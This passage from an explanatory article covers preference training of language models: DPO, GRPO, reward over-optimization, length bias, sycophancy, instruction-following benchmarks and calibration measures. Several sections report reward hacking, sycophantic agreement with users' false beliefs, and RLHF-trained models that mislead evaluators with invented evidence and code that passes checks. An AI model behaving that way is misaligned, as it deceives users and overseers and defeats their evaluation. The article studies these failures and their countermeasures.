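| Answer C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
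| Average reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 |
| KL divergence from reference | | 0 | 0.30 | 1.06 |

At β = 1, the weights are 0.6 × 1, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.1 × 7.39, which sum to 2.15. Dividing each weight by this sum gives the probabilities. Answer C, the best one, is still not the most likely, because the reference model rarely gave it. Halving β squares the multipliers and raises C's probability to two-thirds.

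Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the answers' final probabilities, because the constant cancels when dividing by Z, so it doesn't matter that the reward model's scores have no natural zero. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, no reward can raise it, so training can only promote answers that the model could already have written. Because the multiplier depends only on the reward, an answer's final probability need not match its chance of being correct.

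Developers can't compute π* directly because Z sums over every possible answer. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid computing Z. The logarithm of the optimum gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

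In the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two rewards matters. Both answers in a comparison have the same prompt, so they have the same Z(x), which cancels. Substituting into the reward model's loss leaves

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

where y_w is the answer that the labeler preferred and y_l the one that lost. Every quantity here is a probability that a language model can compute. The table above provides a check. At β = 1, answer C's probability rose from 0.10 to 0.343 and answer B's from 0.30 to 0.378. The difference between the logs of these two ratios is 1, which is exactly the difference between the answers' rewards.

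In direct preference optimization, the policy acts as its own reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) as an implicit reward. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on each pair is log 2, or 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the implicit rewards rank wrongly are weighted more heavily. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

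The coefficient β has a large effect on how far the policy must move to fit a preference. With β = 0.1, the policy predicts a 73% preference only once it has changed the odds between the two answers by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In a long answer, small changes to the probabilities of hundreds of tokens can add up to a factor this large.

DPO needs no separate reward model or value function, and the policy writes no answers during training. It can reuse existing preference data and runs much like supervised fine-tuning. The main disadvantage is that the policy never gets feedback on the answers it currently writes. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that DPO can do much worse when the preference data differ from what the model writes, while RLHF can score new answers with a reward model that generalizes beyond its training pairs. The DPO loss depends only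 on how much more likely the preferred answer becomes relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less likely and probability moves to answers that nobody has compared.

Developers can recover much of the loss by running DPO in rounds. In each round, the policy generates new answers, a preference model labels them, and DPO trains the policy on the new pairs. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that this consistently worked better than training once on a fixed dataset. A separately trained preference model also judged the new answers more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, so a separate reward model is still useful even though DPO doesn't require one.

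### GRPO and comparisons between methods

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a variant of PPO that drops the value function. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If four answers to a math problem earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25. If all four are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. GRPO became popular for training models to reason, where a program can check the answers.

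*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), one of the largest controlled comparisons, reports about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models, all using the same code. The models trained on grade-school math problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO solved 58.0% of the test problems, supervised fine-tuning 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. At 7 billion, DPO reached 83.9% and supervised fine-tuning 76.4%, barely above the starting model. Li ran no online reinforcement learning, such as GRPO, at that size. None of 19 modified versions of DPO was significantly better than the original.

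The methods' scores differed by up to 19.3 points on the kind of problem used in training, but by only about half a point on harder math and on general tests. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7% when the grading program required a fixed answer format and 62.9% when it didn't, so some of the apparent improvement in math is probably better formatting.

For open-ended requests, the more relevant comparison is from Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on real user prompts, with a reward model choosing the best and worst of the policy's answers as a pair for DPO. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the answers in advance. In the online version, the latest policy wrote them at every step, and in the semi-online version the researchers updated the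 model that wrote the answers every ten steps. GPT-4 judged the results:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3% | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 81.6% | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 59.1 |

GRPO scored higher than online DPO on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge, so the order of the last three rows is uncertain, but the gap between offline DPO and the rest is firm. In a separate experiment on math, offline DPO reached 53.7% on Math500, while every online and semi-online method scored between 57% and 59%. Training the policy on its own recent answers mattered most, and the choice between a DPO loss and a reinforcement learning loss made little difference.

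Earlier comparisons of PPO and DPO had conflicting results. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, describes two from 2024. Xu and colleagues found that PPO was better when carefully tuned, while Ivison and colleagues found that DPO could match it given good preference data. In Ivison's study, better data improved results by 8%, and switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%. The survey recommends SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, as the default for most developers. Li's results suggest more caution, since SimPO was the worst preference method at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion.

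The original DPO experiments, on models with at most 6 billion parameters, favored DPO over PPO. With GPT-4 as the grader, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's, and people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. DPO also beat PPO on a task where PPO had access to the true reward. Because both methods have the same optimum, that result mostly shows how hard PPO was to tune.

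### Over-optimization

All these methods move the policy toward answers that score highly under a learned reward, but that reward only approximates what people want. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model. They used both PPO and best-of-n sampling,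 which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

The proxy's score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

The constant a describes the initial gain and b the damage from over-optimization, and their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, quality peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to its starting level at d = 5. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

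Larger reward models had a smaller b, so policies could train against them for longer. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues suggested two causes. The first is random error, which any proxy has. Picking the highest-scoring answers also picks those whose scores are too high, so the gains are smaller than they look, but under simple assumptions this shouldn't reverse them. The second cause, answers unlike the proxy's training data, probably explains the decline. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, even when they are far too long for readers.

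DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

Gao's study left open how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an answer for a simplified setting in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve. The gain over the starting policy is at most

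σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the standard deviation of the true rewards and p the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logic is that of picking the best from a sample. The expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve grows roughly as σ√(2 log n), and M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the data contain no more information to select on, and any further movement risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

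The square root of a logarithm grows so slowly that, leaving p aside, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41%. To test this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish. The pattern persisted when random noise flipped a third of the labels.

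Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the optimum π*, without training any policies. This matters because Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL budget worked out for one method doesn't carry over to the other.

Over-optimization remains a practical problem, as the sharp decline of one policy in the 2026 story-writing experiments described above shows.

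### Growing length

Once a reward model has learned labelers' preference for longer answers, length is the simplest thing for a policy to exploit. Gao and colleagues mention seeing InstructGPT-style policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. Model judges can have the same bias. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and they had to ask it explicitly about conciseness to bring its judgments closer to people's.

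According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), many evaluations now correct for length, as the AlpacaEval win rates above do. The 2024 study of DPO and related methods added a length correction to the training objective. This changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but the models still over-optimized, perhaps more than before.

### Sycophancy

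Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied view even when that view is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found it in five leading assistants. The paper also found in the preference data that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, with truthfulness and other qualities held constant.

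Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the formula for the optimum to explain how training magnifies such a preference. Suppose a user states something false, and the reference model agrees 20% of the time. If every answer that agrees earns a reward 1 point higher than every answer that corrects the user, the optimum multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(1/β). Agreement rises to 40% at β = 1 and 65% at β = 0.5. If the reference model has high confidence in the correct facts and almost never agrees, training at these values of β raises the rate only slightly.

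To measure how often real reward models favor agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a false suggestion from the user. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the corrections a higher average score on most prompts, but favored the agreeing answers on 30% to 40%. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on the prompts where the reward models favored it and rarer on the others.

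Shapira and colleagues suggest that labelers might reward agreement because it can seem kinder and because labelers sometimes share the user's misconception. If the second reason is important, the problem should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. They present this as a conjecture, but an incident at OpenAI fits it.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, making it markedly more flattering and more willing to endorse users' doubtful ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses to their own prompts. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done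 well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

### Countermeasures

The KL penalty is the standard protection against over-optimization, but in Gao's experiments it had only the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whether or not a penalty had slowed it. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Stopping early also requires knowing when quality has peaked. The reward model's score can't show this, so developers need a separate check, such as fresh human ratings.

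Another approach is to train several reward models and give less reward to answers on which they disagree. This catches errors peculiar to one model, but not errors that all of them learned from the same data. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it.

Developers can also collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that covering a distance d in k rounds rather than one raises the final gold score by b d log k. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that later work also found that retraining slows over-optimization, with diminishing gains. A cheaper option is to correct for the difference between the SFT model's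 answers, which the reward model learned from, and the current policy's answers, which it has to score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) aims to do this.

To limit sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest change to the reward that keeps agreement with false claims from increasing. This change subtracts a penalty from answers that agree with a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of 1 cancels the reward gap and keeps the rate of agreement at 20%. They did not test the penalty in training. It requires reliably detecting agreement, which is often implicit, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector can learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

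Most of these measures bring the policy closer to what labelers would choose, which doesn't help when the labelers are wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), people had a few minutes to check models' answers to questions about long passages and their solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

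## What the training does to instruction-following

### InstructGPT's evaluation

Despite these problems, RLHF made models much better at doing what users ask. The 2022 InstructGPT evaluation is still a useful measure of this effect because Ouyang and colleagues compared the base model with versions from each stage of training. The prompts came from customers who were not in the training data. Labelers compared each model's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model and recorded whether each answer obeyed explicit constraints and whether it made things up.

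Most of these customers had written their prompts for early InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The team therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results changed little. Labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as strongly as the training labelers did.

Besits 85% win rate over GPT-3, the largest InstructGPT model showed more specific improvements. On tasks that should draw only on the supplied text, such as summarization, InstructGPT invented content 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also followed explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often and attempted the wrong task less often. Tone or length could explain part of the overall preference, but they can't easily explain the drop in invented content.

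### What each stage added

A good prompt achieves much of the improvement without any training. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a few-shot prompt, a set of examples placed before the user's request, that would make GPT-3 behave like an assistant. The team kept the one with the highest reward model score. Against GPT-3 with this prompt, InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% (odds of 5.7 to 1) to 71% (2.4 to 1). On the logarithmic scale of the Bradley-Terry model, the prompt closed about half the gap.

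Ouyang and colleagues report significant improvements from plain GPT-3 to prompted GPT-3, then to the SFT model, then to RLHF. InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73.4% of the time, which is within the margin of error of its win rate against prompted GPT-3. Preference training therefore added a lot to both, but these two figures don't show how much the demonstrations added to a good prompt. The comparison with the SFT model is the fairest measure of preference training, although the RLHF stage also used many more customer prompts.

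The researchers also tested whether existing datasets could replace their own demonstrations. FLAN and T0 are collections of standard language tasks, such as classification and question answering, rewritten as instructions. The team trained GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each and kept the version of each model that the reward model scored highest. Labelers rated both models above plain GPT-3 and about level with prompted GPT-3. Against the SFT model, which was trained on data covering only about 13,000 prompts, the FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 model 26.8%. Matching the demonstrations to what users ask for mattered more than the number of examples. Public datasets favor tasks that are easy to score automatically, while most of OpenAI's customers wanted open-ended writing.

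### Transfer and remaining failures

More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, and very little of it concerned code, but the model could often follow instructions in other languages and about code. When a prompt in French asked for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. When the same request was in Swedish, InstructGPT answered mostly in English. When a prompt asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 produced multiple-choice options, though it did answer the question in about half of its attempts. InstructGPT explained the list in plain sentences, but not quite correctly. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts as illustrations and did not measure how often InstructGPT succeeded in these areas.

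InstructGPT tended to accept false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories about the benefits. The researchers suspected that the training data contained too few such questions. The model also gave long, hedged answers to simple questions, as in the cannonball example above. It did worse when a request combined several constraints, such as listing ten movies made in the 1930s and set in France, or required a summary with an exact number of sentences.

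Training a model to follow instructions also makes it follow harmful ones more closely. Asked about shoplifting, InstructGPT gave tips, while GPT-3 listed more questions like the one in the prompt. InstructGPT's average toxicity score was lower than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for respectful text (0.20 compared with 0.23), but higher when the prompt asked for biased and offensive text (0.40 compared with 0.29).

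### The cost on other benchmarks

RLHF also made the model worse at some tasks, an effect the researchers called an "alignment tax". The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension by measuring how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage. Higher scores are better throughout.

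| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, examples in prompt | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuAD, no examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, examples in prompt | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, examples in prompt | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, examples in prompt | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

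When the prompt contained examples, mixing pretraining text into PPO recovered all of the lost performance on SQuAD and about three-quarters of it on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, the model scored higher than GPT-3. The extra text doubled the training time but hardly changed how labelers rated the model's outputs against others.

The score on DROP without examples in the prompt barely recovered. Most of that loss was already present after SFT, so preference training was not the main cause. The loss may come from the format of the answers, because DROP expects a few words and a model that has learned to write helpful sentences loses points for the extra words. Examples in the prompt show the expected format, and with them the SFT model did as well as GPT-3.

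### New ability or better use of old ability

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a result that people often cite as evidence of what RLHF does. Labelers compared GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's answers to 5,214 user prompts, without knowing which model had written which, and judged which answer the user would have wanted. They chose GPT-4's on 70.2% of the prompts. The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain came from human feedback, because GPT-4 also had a stronger base model.

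The other result comes from OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 before and after RLHF. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from text prediction. This result, the success of the few-shot prompt and the transfer to French all fit the view that preference training draws out what a base model can already do. But a multiple-choice question requires little instruction-following, since the model only has to give the right letter the highest probability.

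Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead models to repeat common myths. They tried three prompts, two of which told the model to research its answers carefully and avoid myths. The largest GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative only 23% to 25% of the time with each prompt, while InstructGPT reached 69% with a plain question-and-answer prompt. If GPT-3 already had the ability to answer this well, none of the three prompts brought it out. However, InstructGPT's score fell to 32% with the prompt that combined examples and instructions, partly because it declined to comment more often, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the prompt.

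The evidence suggests that preference training mostly changes which answer a model gives, out of those it could give. This can matter as much to a user as the model gaining new knowledge.

### How instruction-following is tested now

Human preferences combine judgments of accuracy, style and instruction-following. Newer tests are designed to measure instruction-following separately. The best known is IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues released in 2023. Each of its 541 prompts contains one to three constraints, drawn from 25 types, that a short program can check.

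Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue and wants the answer in lowercase, without commas, and with the word "light" at least three times. The model writes "Here is the explanation:" on one line, followed by "air scatters blue light more than red light so scattered blue light reaches us from every part of the sky." The answer has no commas and uses "light" three times, but the capital H breaks the lowercase rule, so it meets two of the three constraints and fails the prompt as a whole under strict scoring. Under loose scoring, the program checks again after removing text such as an opening line, and the answer passes. The program doesn't check the explanation itself, so "light light light" would also pass.

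Many models now score above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models on the 25 types of constraint that IFEval tests. They built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as writing two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, lists IFBench among its benchmarks in *All evaluations*.

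IFBench also has a multi-turn version, in which the model answers a request and the user then asks for a rewrite that obeys a constraint. This version can be easier. After training on both kinds of prompt, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 54.8% when the constraint came with the request and 72.9% when it came afterward.

Simple programs can't check responses to many real requests, such as "explain the origins of the tournament", so rubric-based tests use another language model to grade them. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these tests. AdvancedIF has 1,645 prompts with an average of 6 to 10 expert-written criteria each, and the 75 public prompts of ComplexConstraints have 10 to 40 each. Such tests cover more of what users want, but they are expensive to write and depend on the grader's accuracy.

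Goldstein and colleagues' own test, LIFT-Bench, combines both approaches. A model has to write a document on a given topic. In most tasks there is an outline, and each constraint applies to one section. In the rest, every constraint applies to the whole document. The results, published in October 2026, are on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on whole document | Average |
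|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The strongest models handle dozens of constraints well when each applies to a particular section. Adding constraints to other sections hardly affects how well these models write a given section, while GPT-5 nano, a small model, gets steadily worse as constraints are added.

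The whole-document scores are harder to interpret, since GPT-5 nano does as well as GPT-5.5. Some tasks may be flawed. The software that generates them doesn't check whether constraints conflict, and one published example requires a section in German that uses the English word "tournament" three times. The grader, Gemma 4 31B, also makes mistakes. It had an F1 score of 0.73 against human judgments, where 1 is perfect agreement.

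These scores also can't show what human feedback contributed, because they come from finished models that went through many kinds of training. Measuring its contribution requires comparing versions of the same model.

### Training on checkable instructions

Pyatkin and colleagues made this comparison with Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They also continued training the DPO version with RLVR, rewarding it for each constraint that a program found it had met. This training used the constraint types from IFEval and 29 new ones, but none from IFBench. AlpacaEval 2 measures the general quality of answers.

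| Version of Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| SFT and DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Full release, with general RLVR | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| DPO version with RLVR on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| The same, with a reward model added | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

DPO improved general quality a lot and constraint-following somewhat. RLVR on constraints improved constraint-following much further, without using human judgments of the answers. The algorithm also made a difference, because when the same checking programs were used to sort answers into better and worse pairs for DPO, the model scored 79.7% on IFEval, compared with 89.7% for GRPO on the same prompts.

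The improvement on IFBench is better evidence of new ability than the higher preference ratings were, because the model had never trained on the types of constraint IFBench tests. Its score on constraints about individual words rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. Still, the model could already meet these constraints occasionally, so the training may have made it succeed more often rather than taught it a new skill.

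This training lowered the general quality of the model's answers. Its AlpacaEval score fell by 12 points, and GPT-4.1 rated its answers lower when judging them against the request without the constraints. In one extreme case, a prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and required certain keywords and highlighted passages. The model kept repeating the highlighted keywords and never solved the problem. Adding a reward model to the program's checks restored most of the general quality but lost most of the improvement on IFBench.

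Goldstein and colleagues found the same kind of over-optimization when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on Pyatkin's training constraints. By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum and the median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words, and some answers consisted of empty section headings. The model's IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 43.0%, but it did slightly worse on two broader tests, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench.

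The researchers then trained the same model on their own dataset, LIFT-Train, which also rewards covering the required content. The answers did not collapse, and the model's LIFT-Bench score nearly doubled, from 0.42 to 0.82. But it gained at most 1.1 points on the four other instruction-following tests. Rewarding content seems to prevent the worst shortcuts, although neither dataset made this model much better at following instructions in general.

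### Reasoning and obedience to constraints

Many leading models now write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and developers strengthen this behavior with RLVR on problems such as math. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu et al., 2025) tested whether such models still follow simple instructions by adding one to three constraints that a program can check to each of 420 math problems. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints on only 50.7% of the problems.

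To find out whether the training was responsible, the researchers trained four small Qwen models. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model initially met all the constraints on 16.0% of problems. Training it to imitate long reasoning from a stronger model lowered this to 7.9%. Reinforcement learning on math alone lowered it from 16.0% to 10.5%, while accuracy on math benchmarks rose from 13.6% to 28.4%. The other three models lost less, usually one or two points. All four followed few constraints to begin with, so these experiments are weak evidence about well-trained assistants.

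Length seems to be part of the problem. Fu and colleagues continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with different limits on the length of its responses:

| Version | Met all constraints | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 17.1% | 36.1% |
| Limit of about 1,000 tokens | 19.1% | 28.7% |
| Limit of about 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 39.8% |

The researchers suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. When they repeated the constraints at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B met all of them on 59.3% of problems, up from 43.8%, but its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

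Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, isolated the effect of reasoning while answering by switching it on and off in the same models. On IFEval, reasoning lowered the scores of five Qwen3 models by 0.6 to 3.5 points. Three of four Hunyuan models improved slightly, and the fourth did not change. The average changes were small, but 10% to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail in the Qwen3 models. Reasoning helped with constraints that require planning across the whole answer, such as counting or structure. It hurt on constraints that one stray word or comma can break. Much of this loss came from changes in answer length. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss on these constraints shrank from 8.5 points to about 2.

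Other studies also disagree about whether reasoning helps models follow instructions. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that explicit reasoning can make them follow instructions less well. One remedy it proposes is a classifier that decides when a prompt needs reasoning. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) also describes a tension between reasoning and strict instruction-following, and tries to reduce it by merging models instead of retraining them. By contrast, *ImpRIF* (2026) reports that rewarding the quality of a model's reasoning improved its ability to follow complex instructions. Pyatkin and colleagues got some of their best IFBench scores, around 54%, by training base models to reason before answering prompts with constraints. Their already post-trained counterparts reached about 45%, but the two groups differed in more than their use of reasoning.

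These results are compatible if the main problem is what the reward measures. Rewarding correct math doesn't train a model to obey a word limit, but rewarding it for meeting constraints can teach it to use its reasoning to meet them. The same may apply to instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to think in. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that even the best open model it tested followed such instructions less than 25% of the time, and that the models did worse on harder problems.

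## How a model's confidence is measured, and how it changes after training

A model can meet every constraint in a request and still get the facts wrong, so users need to know how far to trust its answers. Early tests found that RLHF badly damaged calibration. Some later studies found little further damage, and others found that the model's confidence remained useful if researchers measured it differently. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things.

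### Four signals of confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is token confidence, the probability the model assigns to its answer. On a multiple-choice question, if the model assigns the letter B a probability of 0.8 as the next token, its confidence in B is 0.8. For a longer answer, researchers multiply the probabilities of all the tokens. If the answer has T tokens, they often then take the T-th root of the product, so that long answers don't look uncertain merely because they are long.

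This still measures confidence in one wording. A model may strongly favor George Washington as the first US president but split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give this example to explain why they showed models lettered answer options.

Measuring agreement among repeated samples avoids the problem of wording. Researchers ask the same question ten times, for example, group the answers that mean the same thing, and use the largest group's share as the confidence. This method also works when a developer doesn't release token probabilities, but it fails on questions with many right answers. A model asked to name a composite number below 100 could give ten different correct answers, and its measured confidence would be only 10%.

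Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses when asked, such as "I am 80% sure". Researchers can ask for it on almost any task, but the result depends on how they phrase the question. Kadavath and colleagues combined stated and token confidence. They showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false, and read the token probability of A. This probability was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no examples, but reasonably well calibrated when it contained 20.

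Finally, a model's behavior can signal confidence, such as when it hedges or declines to answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that users see only the text, so they rely on behavior and stated confidence. Token confidence is more useful to researchers and to software that decides when to pass a question to a person. These signals can differ within the same model, so a result about one may not hold for the others.

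### Scoring calibration

Researchers usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort answers into bins by confidence, then plot the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few answers.

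Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 42 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
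| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 0.6 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at confidence 0.9 costs 0.81, while a right one costs only 0.01. At confidence 0.6, the costs are 0.36 and 0.16. The score for the example is

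(42 × 0.01 + 18 × 0.81 + 24 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.246

A lower Brier score is better. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected score for giving it confidence p is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is lowest at p = 0.7. Exaggerating confidence therefore never improves the expected score.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC in the example is 0.55, barely above the 0.5 that random confidence would give.

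To see what each measure misses, suppose someone changes the confidences in the example but leaves the answers alone:

| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
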